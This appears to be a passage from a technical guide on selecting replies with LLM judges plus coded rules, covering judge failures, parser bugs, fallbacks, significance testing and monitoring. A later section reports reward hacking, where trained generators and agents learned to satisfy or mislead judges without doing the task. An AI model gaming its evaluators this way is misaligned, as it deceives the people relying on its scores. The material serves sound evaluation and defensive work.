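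| Failure | Second attempt |
|---|---|
| Timeout or rate limit | Wait briefly, then send the same request |
| Unreadable or incomplete reply | State the error and repeat the required format |
| Reply cut off at the length limit | Allow more tokens or ask for a shorter answer |
| Refusal | Try a different judge, or go straight to the rules |

Resending an identical request at a temperature of 0 will often produce the same faulty reply. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues instead sent a follow-up message that named the error and repeated the format. In the setting shown above, this repaired 92% of the invalid replies to lists of 40.

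The retry message should ask the judge only for a valid reply, not to reconsider its verdict. When Biskupski and Kleber had judges review and correct their own verdicts, nearly all combinations of model and prompt became less accurate, though the stronger models lost very little accuracy.

Retrying may not help when a judge refuses to score an answer. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found that their judge, Claude, refused to score any answer to two of six safety questions. The provider returns such a refusal as a successful response, so code that checks only for network errors will miss it. Eight of the project's earlier reports had averaged the other four questions without mentioning the missing scores.

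If one judge declines a request, another may accept it. In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined a quarter of the items from a medical collection, while another declined none. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a two-stage system that uses a second judge whenever the first returns an invalid verdict.

One retry is usually enough for a selector. If 2% of calls fail at random, only 0.04% fail twice in a row, so a second failure probably has a cause that a third attempt won't fix. Research programs can take longer. *Likert or Not* allowed three retries, two seconds apart, but a customer in a chat window may not wait that long. The selector should set a time limit for the whole choice as well as for each call.

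### When one score is missing

A judge that scores candidates one at a time may fail on just one of them. Suppose the shop's judge scores B, C, D and E as before but fails on A, which passes every rule. At w = 0.7, A's combined score depends on what the selector uses in place of the missing judge score.

| Treatment of A's missing score | A's combined score | A's place |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 0.30 | fourth |
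| Count it as 0.5 | 0.65 | second |
| Use A's rule score alone | 1.00 | first |

With the judge's usual score of 0.75, A would have had a combined score of 0.825 and come second. *Likert or Not* counted missing scores as zero, as Mistral's sample code does, and put any document missing from a ranking in last place. That is reasonable when most of the 100 documents a search returns are irrelevant, but with five replies it can rule out the best one.

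Using the rule score alone gives A an unfair advantage, because A can reach 1.0 just by passing every rule, while the other replies also need the judge's top score. A reply that caused the judge to refuse or break its format would then be more likely to win. Using the middle value instead ranks A correctly here, but it would give the same rank to a nonsensical reply that passed every rule.

Errors from handling missing scores don't necessarily average out, because scores tend not to go missing at random. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for an AI dental-hygiene coach, missing scores were concentrated in particular judges and criteria, and one judge had more of them on longer prompts. If long replies cause more missing scores, counting a missing score as zero penalizes long replies, and using the rule score alone favours them.

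It is fairest to treat every candidate in the group the same way. If A's score is still missing after the retry, the selector should drop the judge's scores for all five replies and choose by the rules alone. Giving all five a judge score of 0.5 would lead to the same choice, because adding the same amount to every total doesn't change the order.

Dropping all the scores whenever one is missing discards many usable scores when groups are large. If 1% of scores are still missing after a retry, and the failures are independent, about 5% of groups of five will lack at least one score, but 33% of groups of 40 will. The selector can keep the other scores if the same candidate wins whether the missing score takes its lowest or highest possible value. If E's score is missing, E can reach at most 0.7 + 0.075 = 0.775, so B wins with 0.85 regardless. If A's score is missing, any value above 0.79 would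 make A the winner, so the selector should drop the judge's scores.

When a ranking omits a candidate, the selector has to try that candidate in every position, because inserting it pushes others down. Suppose the judge returns "B, A, D, C" and omits E. B wins if E belongs in second place or lower, but if E belongs in first, E beats B by 0.775 to 0.675. The selector should therefore reject this ranking, even though E is unlikely to deserve first place.

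### Choosing without the judge

On the rules alone, A and C tie at 1.0, followed by D, B and E. The selector needs a fixed way to break the tie so that the same candidates always produce the same choice. It could take the reply generated first, or use an extra check, such as whether the reply names the product. Python's `max` returns the first of several tied candidates, so if the program has shuffled the replies to reduce order effects, it must restore their original order before calling it.

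This short version of the selector returns both its choice and the path that led to it:

```python
def select(candidates):
    labels = [c.label for c in candidates]
    for path in ("judge", "retry"):
        ranking = ask_judge(candidates, correction=(path == "retry"))
        if ranking and sorted(ranking) == sorted(labels):
            return best_combined(candidates, ranking), path
    return best_by_rules(candidates), "rules"
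```

Here `ask_judge` returns a list of labels, or `None` after a timeout, a refusal or an unreadable reply. For simplicity, the code rejects every incomplete ranking.

Candidate C might pass all four rules and still promise a refund the shop doesn't offer. If the shop has a default candidate, such as an approved message that confirms the request and links to the returns page, sending that is safer.

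Some cases should go to a person. The rules alone may be good enough to choose a reply to a customer who wants to return a lamp, but not to one whom the lamp has injured. Returning no candidate can also be right if the rest of the program can handle it. A news site, for example, could keep its current title.

An outage can suddenly increase the number of cases sent to staff. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 messages a day and normally sends 1% of them, about 100, to staff. If every failed judgment also goes to staff, a one-hour outage at the judge's provider adds about 400 more. The shop therefore also needs a default for cases that staff can't reach in time.

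### How three libraries handle failed judgments

*Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge*, from the machine-learning library PyTorch Geometric, has a judge score each answer with two prompts and averages the results. It makes up to 200 attempts with one prompt and 20 with the other. If only one prompt yields a score, the code is meant to keep that score. If both fail, it returns NaN ("not a number"), and according to its comments, users should skip such values.

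Marking a score as missing is better than inventing one, but using NaN can make a selector choose the wrong candidate. Python treats every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN as false, so `max` picks a candidate with a NaN score if it comes first in the list, whatever the others scored, and never picks it otherwise. PyTorch Geometric uses `max` to keep the valid score when one of two prompts fails, which works only if the second prompt failed.

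Kerb, a Python library with functions for evaluating text, gives an answer half the maximum score if the judge call fails or the reply contains no number. If the builder supplies no judge, Kerb calculates a score from simple rules, one of which rates longer texts as more complete. Both substitutes carry the same metric name as real judge scores, so only the accompanying explanation distinguishes them. When a comparison of two texts fails, Kerb records no winner, as it does for a tie.

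Zeph (2026) is a library that tries a cheap language model first and moves to a more expensive one if the answer looks poor. When its judge fails, it scores answers with rules instead. According to its documentation, these rules detect empty, repetitive or broken text, but not false statements. Any ordinary reply of more than 50 characters gets the full score, so the rules couldn't choose among the shop's five replies. Zeph logs a warning when the judge times out, but records other failed calls only in debug messages, which many programs switch off in normal use.

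The parsers in all three libraries can also misread a perfectly clear reply.

| Library | Judge's reply | Intended score | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Geometric | "2 out of 4" | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Kerb | "On a scale of 1 to 5, I give this a 4" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Zeph | "3/10" | 0.3 | 1.0 |

PyTorch Geometric looks for a 4 anywhere in the reply before it looks for a 2. Kerb takes the first number if it finds no "Rating:" label. Zeph removes the slash from "3/10", reads the number as 310 and caps the result at 1. Wrong scores produced this way do more harm than a missing score, because they don't trigger the fallback.

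### The danger of a silent fallback

A fallback that leaves no record can make a broken judge look like an improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that tried changes to a judge's prompt and kept those that brought the judge's scores closer to human scores. One change deleted the scoring instructions. The judge then returned unreadable text, and the parser fell back to a score of 3 each time. Since 3 was closer to the typical human score than the original judge's erratic 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program kept the broken prompt until a person noticed.

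After another prompt change, a model returned correct answers as a list, but the scoring program accepted only a single object and crashed. Depending on how the system handled the crash, it either stopped or recorded a pass rate of 0% and undid the harmless change.

When the judge stops working, for example because its temperature setting was rejected, the failure is hard to notice because the rules still remove the worst candidates. The selector should therefore record which path it used to choose, the type of failure, the number of attempts and the judge's raw replies.

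Refusals need their own category in these records. Providers mark them differently, and *JudgeSense* points out that code recognizing only one provider's marker would report a refusal rate of zero for all the others. Menezes and colleagues recommend recording the refusal rate for each item, because an average can hide a topic the judge never assesses.

### When the ranking is upside down

A complete ranking can pass every check and still be in the wrong order. Kerb's code for comparing two texts can cause this because it picks A as the winner whenever the reply contains the words "Output A". It would count "B. Output A is vague" as a win for A. The judge's instructions can also reverse the order. In some prompts in an early version of *JudgeSense*, "yes" meant that a statement was accurate, while in another it meant that the statement contained errors, but the program interpreted every "yes"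 the same way.

Suppose the shop's ranking is reversed to E, C, D, A, B. The judge alone would pick E, the worst reply. In the weighted sum at w = 0.7, C scores 0.825 and beats E, which scores 0.775, because C passes all four rules and E passes only one. The table compares the methods when the judge works, when it returns nothing and when its ranking is reversed.

| Method | Judge works | No ranking | Reversed ranking |
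|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | B | no choice | E |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.7 | B | A or C | C |
| Length gate, then judge | A | A, C, D or E | E |
| Judge within rule groups | A | A or C | C |
| Rules as tie-breaker | B | A or C | E |
| Default with a check | D | D | D |

The weighted sum avoids the worst reply but doesn't find the best one, since the working judge ranked C fourth. Above w = 0.75, E wins again. The rules can correct a reversed ranking only if the bad candidates fail enough of them. If E had failed one rule instead of three, it would have won at w = 0.7 by 0.925 to 0.825.

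### When protection is worth its cost

Giving the rules some weight protects against a bad judgment, but it makes some choices worse when the judge is right. Let c be the average quality lost when the judge works, g the average quality saved when it fails, and p the share of inputs on which it fails. The expected loss is (1 − p)c and the expected saving is pg, so the protection pays when

p > c/(c + g)

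If including the rules lowers quality by c = 0.02 when the judge works and raises it by g = 0.40 when the judge fails, on a scale from 0 to 1, the break-even failure rate is 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%. If the rules improve the choices even when the judge works, c is negative and the rules are worth including at any failure rate.

The rate p should include only failures that the validity check misses, because the fallback handles the rest regardless of w. Suppose the judge fails on 6 of every 100 inputs and the check catches 5. Of the 95 rankings that pass the check, only about 1% are bad, well below the break-even rate. Improving the check can therefore remove the need to weight the rules so heavily.

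An average failure rate can also hide a run of bad choices. A yearly rate of 1% might come from bad choices spread evenly through the year, or from a parser error that reverses every ranking for three or four days. The formula gives the same result for both, but a shop that couldn't tolerate several days of bad replies may want the protection even below the break-even rate.

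## Testing the selector before and during use

Before deploying a combined selector, a builder can test whether it beats the judge alone and the rules alone. The test needs a few hundred stored groups of candidates, a person's choice from each group, and a program that runs every selector on the same groups.

### Comparing selectors on stored groups

Suppose the lamp shop stores 200 customer messages, each with the five replies its generator wrote. An editor reads each group in shuffled order, without seeing any scores, picks the best reply and marks the unusable ones. The shop also saves the judge's answers and the result of every rule. The results might look like this:

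| Selector | Editor's choice selected | Unusable reply selected |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 40 | 38 |
| First reply generated | 43 | 36 |
| Rules alone | 78 | 9 |
| Judge alone | 112 | 15 |
| Length gate, then judge | 117 | 6 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.55 | 120 | 7 |

The row for the first reply shows what the shop would get without generating extra candidates. The rows for the rules and the judge show the results a combination has to beat. Both columns matter because a selector can match the editor more often and still send more unusable replies. If the editor also rates every reply, the shop can add average quality and recovery. It should also record ties for first place, uses of the fallback and judge calls per group.

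A second editor should label some of the same groups. If two editors pick the same reply in only 70% of groups, a selector that matches one of them 70% of the time is doing as well as the other editor. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, made this comparison on two collections. On one, the best judge's agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.753, compared with 0.920 among people. On the other, the corresponding figures were 0.620 and 0.562, so there was little room for improvement.

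It also helps to count how often the rules are right when the judge is wrong. If the rules pick the editor's choice in 30 of the judge's 88 failures, always choosing correctly between the two would get 142 groups right, well above the weighted sum's 120. If they do so in only 3, adjusting w isn't worth the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), passing a fast judge's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight, because the two judges made most of their errors on the same items.

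#### Why the candidates should be close

The stored groups should come from the real generator, prompt and settings, even if the replies look much alike. Obviously bad candidates would inflate the results, as they did in Landesberg's study. In its main experiment, differences between prompts, which don't help a selector choose, made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference labels.

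Matching candidates on an irrelevant feature makes the test stricter still. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* used pairs of answers that differed by at most 20 words and 25% in length, so a judge could gain little by favouring long answers. Results also need breaking down by type of input. In a 485-item test from the same paper, one judge passed overall, but under the stricter of two prompts it chose the labelled answer on only 58 of 154 items about following precise instructions. An overall average would hide this weakness on items that coded rules often handle well.

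### Is the difference larger than chance?

In the shop's results, the weighted sum beats the judge alone by 120 to 112. On most groups both are right or both are wrong, and those groups don't help to separate them. Suppose they differ on 20 groups: the sum is right and the judge wrong on 14, and the reverse is true on 6. If the two selectors were equally good, each of these groups would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would then occur with probability

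p = 2 × P(at least 14 heads in 20 tosses) = 0.115

That split over 20 disagreements is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but this does not mean the selectors are equal. The 95% interval for the sum's true share of wins is 46% to 88%, so the sum could be slightly worse than the judge or much better.

This calculation is the exact form of *McNemar's test*. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), on a language model for Yiddish, compares two models with the same Python function:

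```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(14, 20, 0.5).pvalue   # 0.115
```

The number of disagreements determines what the test can detect, whatever the total number of groups.

| Groups on which the selectors differ | Least uneven split with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 5 | none |
| 6 | 6 to 0 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 |
| 50 | 33 to 17 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 |

*SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within their permissions, publishes a similar table for its 45 scenarios, along with the smallest difference it can reliably detect. If the weighted sum truly wins 70% of disagreements, the shop needs about 50 disagreements for an 80% chance of a significant result. At 20 disagreements per 200 groups, that requires about 500 groups.

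To save the editor some reading, the shop can run both selectors first and show the editor only the groups where they pick different replies, in random order and without saying which selector picked which. Each of these groups then counts as a win or a loss unless the editor calls a tie, even if neither pick is the best of the five.

Comparing selectors on the same groups greatly reduces the number of groups needed. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. The paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as a standard formula that treats the two models' results as unrelated. Even so, 11 of the 40 displayed differences were too small for the leaderboard to detect reliably.

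The coin-toss calculation assumes the groups are independent. Ten messages from one customer about one lamp are closer to one observation than to ten. When Kotawala treated questions on the same subject as related, unresolved gaps between neighbouring models on another leaderboard rose from 4 to 6 out of 9. The shop should also fix the number of groups in advance, because checking every day and stopping at the first p below 0.05 produces false successes.

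Testing many combinations has the same effect. The *Holm correction* accounts for this with a stricter threshold. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and so on until one fails. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between a judge model and the next larger or newer one, and only two differences remained significant after this correction.

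### Choosing w on one set and reporting on another

If a weight is chosen because it did best on certain groups, its score on those groups will usually overstate how well it does on new ones. Suppose ten selectors each pick the editor's choice 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On 200 groups, the best of the ten will score about 65% by luck alone. Neighbouring values of w mostly pick the same winners, so the best one's score is inflated by less.

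The shop should therefore choose w, the rules and the judge's prompt on one set of groups and report results on another. Messages from the same customer should go in the same set, and so should articles about the same event. If the shop changes the selector after seeing results on the second set, it has used that set for tuning and needs new groups for the next report. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* kept its main test separate by using 102 items that shared no prompt with its earlier studies.

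When there are too few labels for one set to choose w and another to test it, *cross-validation* makes better use of them. The shop divides 200 groups into five parts, chooses w on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until it has tested on every part. Each group is therefore tested with a weight chosen without it. The five weights may differ, so the combined result describes the procedure for choosing w more than any single value.

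### Breaking the judge on purpose

A builder can test what happens when the judge fails by replacing the stored judge replies with faulty ones and running the selectors again. This takes no new judge calls and shows behavior that tests with a working judge don't.

| Replacement | Fault it imitates | What the builder should see |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reply | Outage or refusal | The fallback runs, and the log records it |
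| Shuffled ranking | A judge that guesses | The rules still keep out most bad candidates |
| Reversed ranking | A misread scale | A larger loss, but fewer bad winners than with the judge alone |
| The order in which the candidates appear | A judge that always favours the first position | The same position keeps winning, which monitoring should detect |
| The same score for every candidate | A parser that returns a default value | The rules and the tie-breaker decide |

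Only the empty reply should fail the validity check. The other replies are well formed, so any protection against them has to come from the rules. A single shuffle may produce a good order by chance, so the builder should average the results of many shuffles.

For the five lamp replies, running all 120 possible rankings gives the exact result of shuffling. The table shows how often each reply wins.

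| Selector | A or C | D | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.7 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.45 | 85% | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Length gate, then judge | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Judge within rule groups | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At w = 0.7, the weighted sum still selects reply E in one ranking out of ten, even though E fails three of the four rules. The length gate rejects B but makes E more likely to win than with the judge alone, because E passes the gate and fewer candidates remain.

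The builder should compare, over all the stored groups, how much quality drops with and without the rules when the judge's rankings are reversed. Suppose the average quality of the judge's own choices falls from 0.80 to 0.55, while that of the combination falls from 0.79 to 0.71. The rules lower quality by 0.01 when the judge works and raise it by 0.16 when its rankings are reversed. By the earlier break-even formula, the rules improve average quality if undetected reversals affect more than 0.01/0.17, or about 6%, of choices.

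Another easy test is to give the judge two identical candidates, which it should call a tie if ties are allowed. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but it picked a winner on all 80 calls when both texts were empty or contained only spaces. A rule that removes blank candidates before judging keeps this fault from affecting the selection. The paper's protocol does not approve any judge with more than 1% invalid output, however good its other verdicts are.

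### The Judge Reliability Harness

Altering the candidates instead of the judge's reply shows which changes in a text affect the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool for this from the research organisation RAND. The tool takes a set of examples and a judge's settings, has a language model write altered versions of each example, and measures how often the judge gives the expected score. A person can accept, edit or reject each version before the judge scores it.

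The judge's verdict should change after alterations such as rewriting a good answer so that it clearly breaks the grading criteria. It should stay the same after alterations that keep the content, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or changing the length. The tool also submits unchanged copies to measure how much the score varies for the same answer.

Dev and colleagues tried four judges on four collections, and none was reliable on all four. The table gives the average share of expected scores on the three collections that don't involve agents.

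| Alteration | Student essays, scored 1 to 6 | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Extra or missing blank lines | 35% | 62% | 73% |
| Extra spaces within lines | 53% | 55% | 83% |
| Indented lines | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | – | 63% | 50% |

Only the HarmBench results clearly fit Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes of format disrupt judges more than changes of wording. On FORTRESS, which like HarmBench tests how models respond to harmful requests, paraphrasing disrupted the judges more than any change of format did. On the essays, the judges did about as badly on exact copies as on reformatted ones, so random variation could explain most of those failures.

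Each test also has only about ten examples. If a judge gets 5 of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 24% to 76%. The tool is therefore more useful for helping builders generate their own tests than for ranking judges. Those tests still need human review. On a collection of agent transcripts, reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 versions that were supposed to break the criteria.

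The harness tests a judge by itself, but a builder can also run the altered texts through the whole selector. In the bridge example, title C looks like a reversed version of A. If C beats A, both the judge and the rules missed the reversal, and the selector needs a better prompt or another rule.

### When the generator learns from the score

All the tests so far assume that the generator isn't optimized for the combined score. If a builder trains the generator on that score, or keeps rewriting its prompt and retains every version that raises the average, the generator can get better at satisfying the judge and the rules without getting better at the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Stored groups from before these changes won't reveal it, because they don't contain the new kind of candidate.

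Suppose a checker accepts 60 of a model's 100 answers, 50 of them right and 10 wrong. After the model is trained, the checker accepts 80, 45 of them right and 35 wrong. The score has risen by 20 points while the number of right answers has fallen. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions for this and proves that it cannot be detected from the training record alone. Every accepted answer gets the same reward, so the record would look the same if all 80 had been right. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as a person's check of a sample of the accepted answers.

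#### Cases from 2026

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, combines code with an LLM judge to check whether AI agents have completed tasks on a simulated phone. The code compares exact details such as message identifiers, and the LLM judges flexible ones such as the wording of an email. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the combination agreed with people on 98%, compared with 72% for an LLM judge given all the criteria in one prompt.

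When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version, the agent learned to write messages that contained no useful information but that the judge accepted. Adding a check on message style stopped this in later experiments, though they give no figures for how long the fix held. The check was "soft", their term for one that an LLM performs, so the case supports asking the judge a separate question about style but doesn't show that a coded rule would have worked.

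Stronger judges can have this problem too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then trained text generators against the small judges. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the generators' scores rose to nearly the maximum while the stronger judge's ratings fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Detailed grading criteria did not prevent it, even though the judge that used them had an agreement score of 0.90 with the stronger judge (1 is perfect) before the generators were trained.

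With judges that reasoned first, the generator learned to mislead the stronger judge as well, and that judge's ratings rose too. Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading the outputs. The generator also scored highly on a public benchmark that used a different judge, GPT-4.1. A second LLM judge is therefore not a safe substitute for a person when checking a trained generator.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied which checker errors do the most damage. They trained models to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, a task for which code can calculate the true reasons. The models trained against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker measured their true score, which started at 0.731. *Selection error* is how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations.

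| Checker used in training | Selection error | True score after training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cannot tell some related reasons apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each possible reason 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Ignores irrelevant extra reasons | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |

Errors that left the ranking almost intact did little harm. Random errors mostly weakened the training. The checker that didn't penalize irrelevant reasons scored explanations too high, and the model learned to pad its explanations until that checker's score reached 0.94 in one run. Many ordinary rules have the same flaw. A rule that only checks for an order number, for example, doesn't penalize anything else in the reply.

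An LLM judge with a selection error of 0.090 did no measurable harm in the one run Arunkumar and colleagues tried, which ended at a true score of 0.865. When they repeated the experiments with other software and models, the generous checker still tended to do damage, but much less, and they could not explain why. The models they trained had at most about 4 billion parameters. Their advice still applies to a combined score, which should be tested before training for how often it ranks the worse candidate higher and whether it tends to overrate.

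#### Do rules make a score harder to exploit?

Some combinations resist reward hacking for longer. Tao and colleagues got better results by ranking within groups than with a reward model alone, and *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports less reward hacking on medical questions after adding penalties to the score. But two LLM judges that also graded those answers for it hardly agreed, so it is hard to say how much reward hacking the penalties actually prevented.

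Limiting how far training can change the generator may also help. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained without such a limit soon raised the judge's score while its accuracy on school mathematics fell behind. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the worst of this, as did a method that favours versions of the model whose score changes little under small adjustments. Liu and colleagues, however, found that such a penalty did not prevent reward hacking in their experiments. The tasks may explain the difference, since the mathematics judge was given the correct answer and the judges of open-ended writing were not.

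A rule blocks only the behaviour it describes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a rule to block one known weakness of a judge in each of four training runs, and in every run the model found another. They had first taught the model several such weaknesses, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training.

If a builder trains on the combined score, people should regularly rate a sample of new outputs, including some with the highest scores. The builder should stop training if the score keeps rising but the human ratings don't.

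### What to monitor

The generator, the judge and the inputs can change after launch. Most of the useful measurements come from logs the selector already keeps.

| Measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of choices made by the fallback | An outage, a rejected setting or a new reply format |
| Share of choices where the rules overrode the judge's favourite | A reversed ranking, a new judge, or a rule that no longer works |
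| Pass rate of each rule | A change in the generator or a broken rule |
| Share of groups where every candidate passes every rule | The rules no longer affect the choice |
| Position of the judge's favourite in the prompt | The judge is following the order of the candidates |
| Agreement between repeated judge calls | A less stable judge or closer candidates |
| Agreement with an editor on a weekly sample | Errors that the other measures miss |

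A fall in the rate at which rules override the judge can matter as much as a rise. If the rate drops from 18% to zero, probably every candidate now passes every rule or a crash is counting as a pass, though the judge may have improved. With 500 choices a day, chance would move an 18% rate by about 1.7 percentage points from day to day. A jump to 25% is four times that and is worth investigating.

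The selector can measure the judge's consistency by sending it a small share of groups twice, some in the same order and some in a different one. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges they tested, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

They also describe a case where missing logs made a result hard to interpret. When they had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, measured accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But their program had counted every unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A without recording that it had done so, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much came from judges starting to produce readable answers.

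A new judge model needs the whole offline comparison again, because a newer model isn't always better. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in any of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* treats any change to the model, prompt, sampling settings, parser or serving software as a new judge, which is a sensible rule for deciding when to retest.

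The stored groups make it quick to test a new judge. Froger and colleagues reran their 450 labelled cases with two other models as the judge. Agreement with people fell only from 98% to 96%, but the share of successful attempts accepted fell from 95% to 89%. The new judges therefore rejected about twice as many good attempts, which a builder who looked only at overall agreement would have missed.
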